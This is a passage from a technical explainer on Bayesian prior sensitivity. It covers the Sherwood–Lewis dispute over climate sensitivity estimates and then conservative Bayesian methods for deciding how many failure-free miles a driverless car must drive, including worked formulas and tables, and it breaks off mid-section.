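The heat that the Earth loses depends on where the oceans warm as well as on how much they warm. Climate scientists call this the pattern effect. Climate models predict a pattern of long-term warming in the tropics that differs from the one observed so far. If the models are wrong about this pattern, the estimates of S from the process evidence and the historical evidence would both be too high, so the errors would not cancel.

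To test this, Sherwood and colleagues combined those two lines alone and gave them a common error with a standard deviation of 0.21 in λ. The 90% range widened only from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C, because most of the error in each line was still independent of the other. This small change is reassuring if 0.21 is about right. In the same simple model, a common error of 0.4, nearly as large as the whole error in the process evidence, would raise the upper limit by almost a fifth instead of 7%.

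### Lewis's lower estimate

In 2022 Lewis repeated the assessment with essentially the same equations but a different prior, a different method for calculating the likelihoods and many different inputs. His median was 2.16 °C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C and a 90% range of 1.55 to 3.2 °C. The median is below the original assessment's robust 66% range, which is possible because he shifted the central estimates from several lines of evidence.

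Lewis used a Jeffreys prior, computed from all the evidence together. This kind of prior is designed to be equivalent whichever parameter an analyst chooses, so it removes the conflict between S and λ. It also avoids the failure seen with 26 decay rates, because Lewis applied it to S alone. He defends it mainly on the grounds of calibration, meaning that a 90% interval should contain the true value in about 90% of repeated uses. For the process evidence, this prior is flat in λ, as in the baseline, but for the paleoclimate evidence it gives more weight to high values of S.

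Lewis also found that the assessment's method of calculating likelihoods understated how well high values of S fit the historical record. The IPCC's sixth report had adopted roughly the same range as the assessment, so Lewis was challenging the accepted range. His 2025 comment breaks the difference down step by step.

| Change, added to those above it | Median of S |
|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues' baseline | 3.1 |
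| Jeffreys prior and corrected likelihood calculation | 3.23 |
| Carbon dioxide forcing, and ratio of equilibrium warming to S | 2.82 |
| Historical temperatures and forcings other than aerosols | 2.64 |
| Cold-period inputs | 2.51 |
| Warm-period inputs | 2.36 |
| Process inputs, mainly clouds | 2.19 |
| Historical aerosols and pattern effect | 2.16 |

The statistical changes raised the estimate slightly, and the new inputs account for the whole reduction. An earlier opinion article by Steven Sherwood and Chris Forest attributed the lower, narrower range mainly to the pattern effect and aerosols, but these lowered the median by only 0.03 °C in this sequence. Sherwood later suggested, in the online discussion of Lewis's preprint, *Comment on "Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* (2025), that the range had narrowed mainly because of the prior. Lewis's figures contradict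 this too, because with his likelihoods and the original inputs, his own prior gave a slightly wider 90% range (2.3 to 5.05 °C) than the flat prior on λ (2.25 to 4.85 °C).

### The dispute over the inputs

Sherwood's other objections are stronger. The largest reduction, 0.41 °C, comes mostly from the forcing. Climate modellers often estimate S by suddenly quadrupling carbon dioxide in a simulation and plotting the planet's energy imbalance against its warming over the following 150 years. They fit a straight line through the points, and its slope gives λ. The imbalance at zero warming gives the forcing, and the warming at zero imbalance gives S (after scaling to a single doubling).

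In most models the points follow a curve, so the line underestimates the forcing. Lewis argues that anyone who uses λ from such a line must also use the line's lower forcing. He says the assessment used the true forcing instead, and he estimates that this made the values of S derived from the process and historical evidence about 16% too high.

Sherwood replies that the assessment took both its feedbacks and its forcing from estimates of the equilibrium response, not from such lines, so lowering only the forcing creates an inconsistency. He adds that the assessment's process evidence gives about 3.1 °C, the same as the climate models. This check is less conclusive than it looks because, by Sherwood's own account, the assessment's λ was slightly higher than the models' and its forcing made up the difference, and Lewis disputes that forcing. Lewis describes lowering the forcing as uncontentious,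 but Sherwood's reply shows that it is disputed.

Sherwood also calls Lewis's choice of inputs one-sided. He says Lewis adopted the IPCC's newer values where they lowered S but not where they would have raised it. He also says Lewis reduced the feedback from low clouds but did not increase the feedback from high clouds, despite new evidence. Lewis answers that the quality of each estimate matters, not its direction.

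That is right in principle, but all six groups of new inputs lowered the median. If six revisions were independent and each was as likely to raise the median as to lower it, all six would lower it only once in 64 times. This doesn't prove that Lewis chose selectively, because new research could have exposed a bias common to the old inputs. The pattern is still a good reason for people who have not already defended a high or a low value to repeat the exercise.

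### Work since the assessment

Recent studies have not agreed on a new range for climate sensitivity. Marvel and Webb (2025) conclude in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* that the estimated range remains large despite advances in combining evidence.

Some newer evidence supports lower values. In *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) find that allowing for the pattern of ice-age cooling lowers estimates of S. Lewis notes that this would have reduced the cold-period estimates in both his analysis and the 2020 assessment. This affects the upper tail because the cold period is the main evidence against high values. In *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026) add process evidence for moderate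 sensitivity. Sherwood, by contrast, cites several recent studies in which the historical pattern effect implies more future warming than simple models fitted to past temperatures predict.

### Effects on the two ends of the range

The next table separates the effects of the prior, the likelihoods and the independence assumption on the 95% upper limit of S.

| Change | 95% limit before | 95% limit after |
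|---|---|---|
| Prior from flat in λ to flat in S | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| The same change, without process evidence | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| All paleoclimate evidence removed | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Shared error between process and historical evidence, without paleoclimate evidence | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Lewis's likelihood calculation | 4.7 | 4.85 |
| Lewis's prior | 4.85 | 5.05 |
| Lewis's inputs | 5.05 | 3.2 |

The prior matters most when there is little evidence. With all three lines of evidence included, the values the analyst puts into the likelihoods matter more than the choice between these priors.

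The lower end of the range for S is much more stable. Every calculation that combines several lines of evidence gives at least a 95% chance that doubling carbon dioxide causes more than 1.5 °C of warming. A policy based only on the premise that emissions cause substantial warming therefore doesn't depend on this dispute. The claim that S is very unlikely to be below 2 °C is less secure. The probability that S is below 2 °C is about 5% at most in Sherwood and colleagues' tests, but roughly a third in Lewis's analysis.

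A policy that depends on the chance of extreme warming has much weaker support. Interpolation again gives a probability that S exceeds 4.5 °C of below 1% with Lewis's inputs and more than 25% with the flat prior on S and no process evidence. Those are extreme choices, but changing only the prior still more than doubles the baseline probability. Bond-Lamberty and colleagues found that leaving out the process and paleoclimate evidence also widened the range of temperatures that Hector, a simple climate model, projected for 2081 to 2100.

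## Safety claims for driverless cars: the worst case over a set of priors

The climate assessments compared a handful of priors, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a driverless car may want the safety claim to hold under every prior compatible with the evidence. The analyst can check this by defining a class of priors and finding the lowest posterior probability of the claim across the class. In conservative Bayesian inference, the class contains every prior that satisfies a few constraints the assessor can justify. Under this method, showing that a car is as safe as a human driver takes 69 million miles without a death if the earlier evidence is strong, and 476 million if it is weak.

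### Four classes of priors

The choice of class determines how bad the worst case can be. Four kinds are common.

- A contamination class contains every mixture (1 − ε) × base prior + ε × q, where ε is the possible error in the base prior and q can be any distribution.
- An interval class fixes the total probability of certain ranges, such as 90% for failure rates up to 0.1%, and leaves everything else open. Pericchi finds such statements natural to elicit but warns that they allow "very wild priors".
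- A density band contains every prior whose density, before rescaling, lies between a lower and an upper curve. The two curves can be very difficult to choose.
- A moment class fixes averages, such as a mean failure rate of one in a thousand.

The table applies them to the device with 100 failure-free trials. It gives the lowest probability that the failure rate is below 1%.

| Class of priors | Before any trial | After 100 trials, no failures |
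|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,999) alone | 0.99996 | 0.99998 |
| Density within a factor of 2.7 of Beta(1,999) | 0.9997 | 0.9999 |
| Beta(1,999) with 10% contamination | 0.90 | 0.957 |
| Beta(1,999) with 20% contamination | 0.80 | 0.909 |
| 90% probability on rates up to 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.957 |
| Mean failure rate of 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.961 |

With 10% contamination, the trials raise the lower bound from 0.90 to 0.957 because the worst prior, unlike Beta(1,999) alone, includes substantial doubt about safety that the trials can reduce.

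### Why the worst priors sit on a few points

A posterior probability is a ratio of two averages over the prior. To find out whether it can fall below some value v, the analyst can subtract v times the denominator from the numerator and check whether the result, which is itself an average over the prior, can be negative. In an interval class, which fixes the probability of each interval, this average is lowest when each interval's probability all sits at the worst point in that interval. If only the mean is fixed, a worst prior needs at most two points, and for the device it puts 90% of the probability on a failure rate of zero and 10% on a rate of exactly 1%. Density bands are an exception because they don't allow a prior to concentrate probability at single points.

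The same reasoning gives the lower bound for a contamination class. The worst q adds nothing to the probability of the claim and as much as possible to the probability against it, so it sits at the failing value with the highest likelihood. If m₀ is the probability of the data under the base prior, P₀ the base posterior probability of the claim and L* that highest likelihood, then

lower bound = (1 − ε) m₀ P₀ / [(1 − ε) m₀ + ε L*]

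For the device, m₀ is 999/1099 = 0.909 and L* is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.818/(0.818 + 0.037) = 0.957. The bound stays at or above 95% for contamination up to about 11.6%. With 20% contamination, reaching 95% would take another 71 failure-free trials.

The bound also depends on how well the base prior predicted the data. Under the uniform prior, 100 clean trials had a probability of only 1/101, so 10% contamination can lower the posterior probability from 0.64 to 0.12.

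Restricting the shape of q makes the bound less severe. If q's density cannot increase with the failure rate, the bound with 10% contamination is 0.987 instead of 0.957. Berger and Berliner also studied choosing the prior in the class that makes the data most probable. For the device, that would put the contamination at a failure rate of zero, which is far too optimistic for a safety claim.

### RAND's 275 million miles

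In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

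The 5% is the chance that a car only as safe as a human driver would pass the test. Calculating the probability that a car which passed is more dangerous than a human driver requires a prior. With a uniform prior, the required mileage is almost exactly RAND's figure, but with the Jeffreys prior, which is also meant to be neutral, it is only about 176 million miles. The uniform prior is a strange belief for anyone testing on public roads, since it gives a one in 92 million chance, before any test driving, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

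Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven more than 270 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June 2026. That is about the distance RAND calculated, but RAND assumed no deaths, and one death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death, but it doesn't give a separate figure for deaths.

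Safety claims about less severe events can be tested with far fewer miles of driving. By RAND's method, about 4 million injury-free miles would show that a driverless car injures people no more often than human drivers do. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The right human benchmark is also uncertain. RAND's covers all vehicles, including motorcycles, on all roads, whereas Waymo's cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, as Quartz (2026) notes.

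### The two-point prior

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) replaced the complete prior with two statements. Engineers had already used conservative Bayesian inference for systems such as nuclear protection software, where a single failure is unacceptable. The version for cars, first published in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), also allows for occasional failures.

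Let p be the limit in the claim, here the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. Let g be the lower rate that the developers aimed for, and let c be the assessor's confidence, before any road test, that the car meets this goal. The first statement is that rates up to g have prior probability c. The second is that the car's rate cannot be below a certain floor, because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is. In the main example, g is one hundredth of the human rate and the floor is 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile.

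After n miles without a death, the likelihood is (1 − θ)ⁿ, where θ is the car's death rate per mile. The likelihood falls as θ rises, so we can find the worst prior in three steps.

1. Any probability between g and p supports the claim, so the worst prior has none there. The remaining 1 − c all lies above p.
2. The clean record does least to rule out rates just above p, so the whole 1 − c sits there.
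3. Of the rates up to g, the clean record supports g itself least, so the whole of c sits at g.

The posterior odds in favour of the claim are then

[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − g) / (1 − p)]ⁿ ≈ [c / (1 − c)] × exp[n(p − g)]

A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the number of miles needed is

n = ln[19(1 − c)/c] / (p − g)

For c = 0.9, the logarithm is ln(19/9) = 0.747. Dividing by 1.079 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles.

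| Prior confidence c | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | 0 |

RAND's 275 million miles correspond to a prior confidence of about 50%. An assessor who starts with more confidence needs fewer miles, even though the method assumes the worst about everything else. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test miles.

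The test is therefore much weaker when prior confidence is high. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death. Most of the assurance comes from the prior confidence. If the evidence justified a prior confidence of only 0.8, the probability after 69 million miles would be 0.89 instead of 0.95.

The goal has much less effect on the number of miles required. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car is ten times safer than a human driver, rather than a hundred times, the requirement rises only from 69 to 76 million miles. The weaker belief is much easier to defend, so it is probably the better one to use.

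The same formula gives manageable distances for undemanding claims. Zhao and colleagues consider farm or factory vehicles with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000. With c = 0.9, the vehicles must drive about 830 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 by RAND's method.

### After one death, and after 43

With k deaths in n miles, the likelihood is θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. A death is strong evidence against very low rates, so the worst place for the confidence c moves from the goal to the floor. For the examples here, the required distance becomes

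n ≈ {k ln(p/floor) + ln[19(1 − c)/c]} / p

Zhao and colleagues give two examples, both for claims stricter than the human rate.

| Method | One death, limit 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 43 deaths, limit 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.24 billion miles | 5.0 billion miles |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.95 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Conservative, c = 0.9 | 3.9 billion | 79 billion |

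The classical figures are the distances over which a car with the stated rate could be expected to show that it has a lower rate than human drivers. This is easier than showing that the car's rate is below the stated one, which is what the other rows are for.

For the original claim, that the car is as safe as a human driver, the formula gives about 1.6 billion miles after one death, compared with 69 million after none. Much of this increase depends on the floor. Raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² reduces the 1.6 billion to about 0.9 billion. With no floor, no amount of driving would be enough, because the worst prior would put the 90% on a rate of zero, which a single death rules out. The floor is meant to describe burst tyres, but it can greatly change how much driving a company must do after a fatal crash, so it deserves as much scrutiny as the prior confidence.

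### Claims stricter than the goal

Under these constraints, no amount of testing can support a claim that the car is safer than its engineering goal, g. The assessor has specified how much prior probability lies at or below g, but not how far below. One prior in the class puts all of it exactly at g, so rates below g have prior probability zero. Testing can't change that, so the lower bound on their posterior probability is also zero.

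A claim only slightly weaker than the goal is possible but requires a very long distance, because the formula for the required distance has p − g in its denominator. With c = 0.9, a limit 10% above the goal requires about 69 billion miles. To support a claim stricter than the goal, the assessor needs separate evidence that justifies assigning some probability to rates below it.

### Worst for one measure, optimistic for another

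The worst prior is different if a regulator cares about the expected death rate instead of the probability that the rate is below a limit. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that this prior still puts probability c on the goal, but puts the remaining 1 − c on a rate q that changes with the distance driven. A very high q would raise the expected death rate most, but a clean record would already have ruled it out, so the worst q lies between the goal and very high rates.

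Suppose c is 0.1 and the car has completed 476 million miles without a death. The prior that is worst for the 95% claim gives an expected rate of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. The worst case for the expected rate is almost four times as high, at 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, and comes from a prior with q at about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. Using this second prior for the 95% claim would be an even worse mistake, because both of its points are below the human rate. It therefore assigns probability 1 to the car being safer than a human driver before the car has driven a mile.

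The choice of measure also changes how much driving is enough. With c = 0.9, about 3.6 million clean miles bring the worst-case expected death rate down to the human rate, compared with 69 million for the 95% claim. The expected rate requires fewer miles because a 90% chance of a very safe car offsets a small chance of a dangerous one. That is reasonable for someone counting expected deaths, but not for a regulator who wants to avoid approving a dangerous car. The regulator has to choose the measure before anyone can calculate a worst case.

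### A general solution

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the problem for any number of intervals. Their example is software that runs on demand, such as a reactor's shutdown system. The assessor wants to know the probability that the software will handle the next m demands correctly after k successes and r failures, but states only the probability that the failure rate lies in each interval.

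The worst prior again has one point per interval. To find the points, the analyst guesses the worst-case probability φ and then moves the probability in each interval to the value of θ that minimises

θʳ(1 − θ)ᵏ[(1 − θ)ᵐ − φ]

The resulting prior gives a new φ, and the analyst repeats the step until φ stops changing. This happened quickly in every case that Salako and Muhammad checked.

If there were no failures in the k past demands, the worst-case prior puts each interval's probability as close as possible to one critical failure rate. It uses the upper end of each interval below that rate, the lower end of each interval above it, and the critical rate itself in the interval that contains it. Lower rates make failure in the next m demands less likely, while higher rates would probably have caused a failure already.

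In one comparison, the software had to have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. The conservative analysis kept only the uniform prior's probabilities of a failure rate below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴.

| Failures | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The stated beliefs are the same in both columns, so the whole difference comes from the shape of the uniform prior within the three intervals. An assessor who chose the uniform prior for convenience would need only a tenth as many tests, because of details that no evidence supports.

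Suppose the assessor has specified only two intervals, the first starting at zero, and there has been a failure. The worst-case probability is then zero, however many successes follow. The worst prior assigns the lower interval's probability to perfect software, which the failure rules out, and the rest to software that always fails. Salako and Muhammad consider this the correct result for such limited beliefs. To avoid it, the assessor needs a third interval and evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

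### Does anyone believe a two-point prior?

The worst-case prior allows only two death rates because the assessor has claimed to know so little, but one objection is that no engineer thinks a car's rate must be either exactly the human rate or exactly a hundredth of it. Salako and Muhammad reply that the constraints represent the assessor's beliefs, and the worst-case prior is only the least favourable prior consistent with them. They add that as the assessor specifies more and narrower intervals, the worst-case answer approaches the one from a complete prior.

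Pericchi distinguishes a class of reasonable priors from a reasonable class of priors. An ordinary sensitivity analysis uses the first, so each prior should be believable on its own, which excludes two-point priors. The second requires only that the class as a whole be reasonable. The reply works under the second interpretation. It also works under the first if the safety claim holds for every prior in the class, because the claim then holds for all the believable ones. If the claim fails, the cause may be a prior that no one would defend.

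How much this matters depends on the driving record. If the record has no deaths, the worst prior is not very strange. The next table compares three priors that all have 90% of their probability at or below the goal and differ only in where the other 10% lies.

| Position of the other 10% | Clean miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| Evenly on a logarithmic scale, from the goal to 100 times the human rate | 0 |
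| Evenly on an ordinary scale, over the same range | 1.5 million |
| Just above the human rate | 69 million |

Under the first prior, a regulator would approve a car that has never driven a mile, even though the prior looks sensible. The third prior is quite plausible, since a team that misses its goal could easily produce a car about as dangerous as a human driver. A regulator has good reason to ask for the 69 million miles unless the company can show that this outcome is unlikely.

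The objection is much stronger after a death. The worst prior then puts 90% on a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, which implies that the software will almost certainly never kill anyone if it meets its goal, a claim hardly any engineer would make. If the assessor can justify putting half of the 90% between 10⁻¹¹ and the goal, the requirement after one death falls from 1.6 billion miles to about 775 million. The sensible response to an unbelievable worst prior is therefore to look for the missing constraint and the evidence for it. A smooth prior would also remove the spike, but it would add many other assumptions.

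### Robust and conservative conclusions

Salako and Muhammad distinguish robustness from conservatism. A conclusion is robust if the lowest and highest answers over the set of priors are close together. In a conservative assessment, all that matters is whether the worst answer is acceptable, however far it is from the best one.

A conclusion can be acceptable without being robust, and vice versa. The device's earlier range of 0.64 to 0.99998 is far from robust, but it is acceptable if the rule requires only 60%. Under Beta(200,800), the probability is practically zero and stays so under moderate changes to that prior, so the conclusion is robust even though the device fails.

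For approving a car, conservatism is the more useful standard because the decision depends only on the lower end of the range. With c = 0.9 and 69 million clean miles, the probability that the claim is true is between 0.95 and 1, and approval doesn't require knowing where in that range it lies. The lower bound holds for every prior in the set, but it assumes that every mile is an independent test with the same death rate.

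A worst-case calculation that considers only the danger of approving driverless cars leaves out the deaths that delay would cause. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that a less strict standard might let driverless cars match the average human driver sooner and save more lives overall, although a crash by a car that isn't ready could provoke a backlash that stops the industry.

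### Justifying the prior confidence

The prior confidence has to come from evidence other than the test miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of dangerous faults, then lowering it to allow for weaknesses in those data. Failure-free driving in simulation can raise the prior confidence. The case for high prior confidence is strongest when a separate safety system can stop the car without relying on machine learning, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods.

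The falling rate at which human safety drivers take over from the software is harder to use. Zhao and colleagues reject it as a direct measure of safety because it depends on how alert the drivers are and how much they trust the car, as well as on how safe the car is. Drivers who trust a car may intervene less often even when they should. They think a forecast based on the trend could still supply the prior confidence if two practical problems are solved. The records would need to be corrected for needless takeovers and for dangerous situations that nobody noticed. The forecasting model would also need to have proved accurate at very high confidence levels, which researchers have rarely checked.

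Direct evidence for the goal is hard to get from past systems, because by RAND's method, showing that one earlier car had a hundredth of the human death rate would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. Confidence that a car meets the goal must therefore come largely from reasoning about its design, and Zhao and colleagues say more research is needed on how to support beliefs strong enough for such targets. Salako and Muhammad suggest replacing single probabilities with ranges. An assessor who can only say that the confidence is between 0.8 and 0.9 would use 0.8 and ask for 144 million miles.

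The company has most of this evidence and should have to present it, but an independent assessor should set the prior confidence. The company has a strong incentive to be optimistic, because raising the prior confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 saves 204 million miles of driving, which would take RAND's fleet of 100 cars more than nine years.

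## Dependent tests and changed conditions: relaxing the failure model for driverless cars

The requirement of 69 million miles without a death depends on the likelihood (1 − θ)ⁿ, which treats each mile as an independent trial with the same probability θ of a fatal crash. If either part of that assumption is wrong, a conservative prior gives no protection. A 5% doubt about independence can make the 95% claim impossible to support, however many miles the cars drive. A 20% doubt that a second city is as safe as the first raises the requirement there to about 170 million miles, even after 69 million miles without a death in the first.

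Independence fails when one cause produces several failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that leads a car to make a series of mistakes. An error can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next error more likely. Engineers have models for such common causes, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that the strength of the dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures.

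The failure rate also changes when a company updates the software or sends the car somewhere new, as *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes.

### When one outcome changes the next

The simplest way to relax independence is to let each outcome depend on the one before it. A model that Klotz published in 1973 does this with two parameters. θ is still the probability of failure on any given mile, and λ is the probability that another failure comes straight after a failure. To keep the overall rate at θ, the probability of a failure after a success must be

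(1 − λ)θ / (1 − θ)

If λ = θ, the miles are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster together, and so do successes. If it is smaller, the outcomes alternate more than chance would produce. The probability of n miles without a failure is

(1 − θ) × [1 − (1 − λ)θ/(1 − θ)]ⁿ⁻¹

With λ = 0.99, failures come in runs that average 100. For small failure rates, 10,000 clean trials then provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones, much as when the engineer ran 100 test cases 100 times each. With λ = 1, the system either always succeeds or always fails. The probability of a clean record is then 1 − θ regardless of its length, so further clean miles provide no information.

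Nobody knows λ before testing, so Salako and Zhao treat it as a second unknown. Their assessor keeps the earlier floor and the confidence c in the engineering goal g, and adds two statements: the probability that outcomes are negatively dependent (λ < θ) and the probability d that they are positively dependent (λ > θ). The remaining probability goes to independence. The lowest confidence in the claim then comes from a prior that puts all of d on a car just worse than the limit p, with λ = 1. Such a car almost always produces a clean record. If d is no more than 1 − c, the posterior odds in favour of the claim are approximately

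c e^(−ng) / [(1 − c − d) e^(−np) + d]

The term d in the denominator doesn't shrink as n grows. Doubt about negative dependence has no visible effect on a clean record.

### The price of a small doubt

The next table applies this formula to the car from the previous section, with 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The claim is still that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

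| Doubt d | Confidence after 69 million clean miles | Clean miles needed for 95% | Highest confidence possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 69 million | approaches 100% |
| 1% | 94.5% | 82 million | 98.8%, at 620 million miles |
| 2% | 93.9% | 100 million | 97.7%, at 550 million |
| 4% | 92.9% | 207 million | 95.5%, at 460 million |
| 5% | 92.4% | no distance is enough | 94.5%, at 420 million |

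A doubt of 1% or 2% is tolerable, but above about 4.5% the car can never pass, because a bad car whose failures are perfectly correlated can produce the same clean record as a good one.

Beyond the distances in the last column, additional clean miles lower the confidence. With a doubt of 1%, it is 97% after 10 billion miles but only 28% after 50 billion. This happens because the worst prior puts the good car exactly at its goal, where 50 billion miles without a death would be very unlikely. No fleet has driven anywhere near that far, so the practical obstacle for cars is the ceiling rather than this decline.

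The decline matters more for software with less demanding targets. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider a nuclear protection system that may fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. They use a complete prior for the failure rate and a 5% doubt about independence in each direction. With one of their priors, Beta(1,10000), confidence that the system meets this target peaks at about 83% after roughly 22,000 clean tests, then falls towards zero. At the peak, an analyst who assumes independence would report 96%.

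Small doubts about independence can also change the failure rate that the tests support. After 100,000 clean tests with a goal of 10⁻⁵, Salako and Zhao have 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the tests are independent. With a 0.35% doubt about independence, that limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. By their formula, a doubt of 0.25% gives a limit of only about 8 × 10⁻⁵, assuming 70% prior confidence in the goal (which reproduces the 4.7 × 10⁻⁵). The limit jumps when the doubt is slightly larger, because the doubt alone then accounts for the full 1% chance of error that 99% confidence allows.

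Confidence in a system that might be fault-free does not decline in the same way, but it still has an upper limit. If an assessor is 70% confident that a simple protection system has no faults, a doubt of 1% caps confidence at 98.6%. Car software relies on machine learning, so nobody can reasonably give it much chance of being fault-free.

A few failures can eventually produce more confidence than none, because an isolated failure followed by a success rules out λ = 1. With enough failure-free miles afterwards, the confidence can approach 100%, but each failure greatly increases the distance required. If the failures are isolated and d is at least as large as c, the confidence stays at zero whatever follows.

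λ = 1 is absurd as a description of a car, which would have to crash on every mile or on none, but it is more plausible as a description of a test. Salako and Zhao mention test cases that happen to be easy and checking software that misses real failures, either of which could produce clean results indefinitely. An assessor can investigate both. Suppose this work rules out the extreme cases and shows that failures would come in runs averaging no more than ten (λ up to 0.9). A 5% doubt then requires about 195 million clean miles, whereas no distance was enough before. Evidence about how failures cluster can therefore be more useful than any amount of additional driving.

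### A new city or a new software version

A company that has tested a car in city A, or with version A of its software, will want to use that record for city B or version B. Zhao and colleagues give A and B separate failure rates and add one constraint, the confidence φ that B is no worse than A. The assessor still has confidence c that A meets the goal, but makes no separate statement about whether B does.

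If φ is 1, miles in A count fully as miles in B, so 69 million clean miles in A are enough for both. With any doubt, the worst prior has three points:

1. Both cities are at the goal, with probability c + φ − 1.
2. Both are just worse than the limit, with probability 1 − c.
3. A is nearly perfect and B is just worse than the limit, with probability 1 − φ.

After n_A clean miles in A and n_B in B, the posterior odds that B meets the limit are approximately

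(c + φ − 1) e^(−(n_A + n_B)g) / [(1 − c) e^(−(n_A + n_B)p) + (1 − φ) e^(−n_B p)]

Miles in A can't reduce the last term, because a nearly perfect A would produce a clean record anyway. The table gives the clean miles needed in B for 95% confidence when c = 0.9.

| Clean miles in A | Needed in B, φ = 99% | Needed in B, φ = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 19 million | 177 million |
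| 360 million | 0 | 161 million |
| 50 billion | 362 million | 662 million |

(Zhao and colleagues put the 177 million at around 170 million.)

At first, clean miles in A reduce the testing needed in B because they make the second possibility unlikely. After billions of miles, they also make the first less likely, because even a car at the goal would probably have killed someone by then. That leaves the third possibility, which takes more testing in B to exclude. With φ = 99%, this begins to matter only after about 14 billion clean miles in A. Like the decline under dependence, this effect comes from placing the good car exactly at its goal, and a regulator can ignore it for now.

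In the 80% column, B needs more than twice the 69 million miles that A needed, even though A has already passed and B is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessment of A rests on 90% confidence in the engineering goal, while the assessment of B rests only on the weaker comparison with A. Discarding A's record and starting again in B would reduce the requirement to 69 million miles only if the 90% confidence also applied in B. Much of the design evidence should carry over for the same car in a similar city, so an assessor would do better to state that confidence explicitly than to leave it out.

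Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use a car's winter driving record as evidence about its safety in summer. They want to show that its summer failure rate is below one in 1,000 scenarios. They assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confidence that its failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter. By their estimate, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. They support the 90% figure with the share of adverse scenarios, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer. Those shares make it plausible that summer is no worse, but choosing 90% is a judgement, and the whole transfer depends on it.

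Another approach is to estimate how much cities differ. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, models 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, with separate effects for cities and software versions. In the estimates of crash rates, each city's own record gets between 12% and 46% of the weight, and the rest comes from pooling. The model can therefore use other cities' records without counting them in full. But four cities give little information about how different a fifth might be. With half-normal(0,1) hyperpriors on the variation, the predictions for new cities spanned several orders of magnitude, so Jang tightened the scale to 0.5 for cities and versions. The antibody survey had the same difficulty with three studies of test sensitivity.

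### Failures of unknown type

A failure model can also leave out details that the records don't contain. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by missing a danger (a false negative). The claim concerns the combined rate of these failures.

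Companies may not know which type of failure occurred. If the monitor brakes and there is no crash, that doesn't prove braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on a simulation.

Salako and Muhammad compare an assessor who knows only the number of failures with one who also knows their types. Both assessors have 90% prior confidence that the total failure rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision. Both also assume a tiny lower bound, either on the total rate or on the rate for each type. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real fleet.

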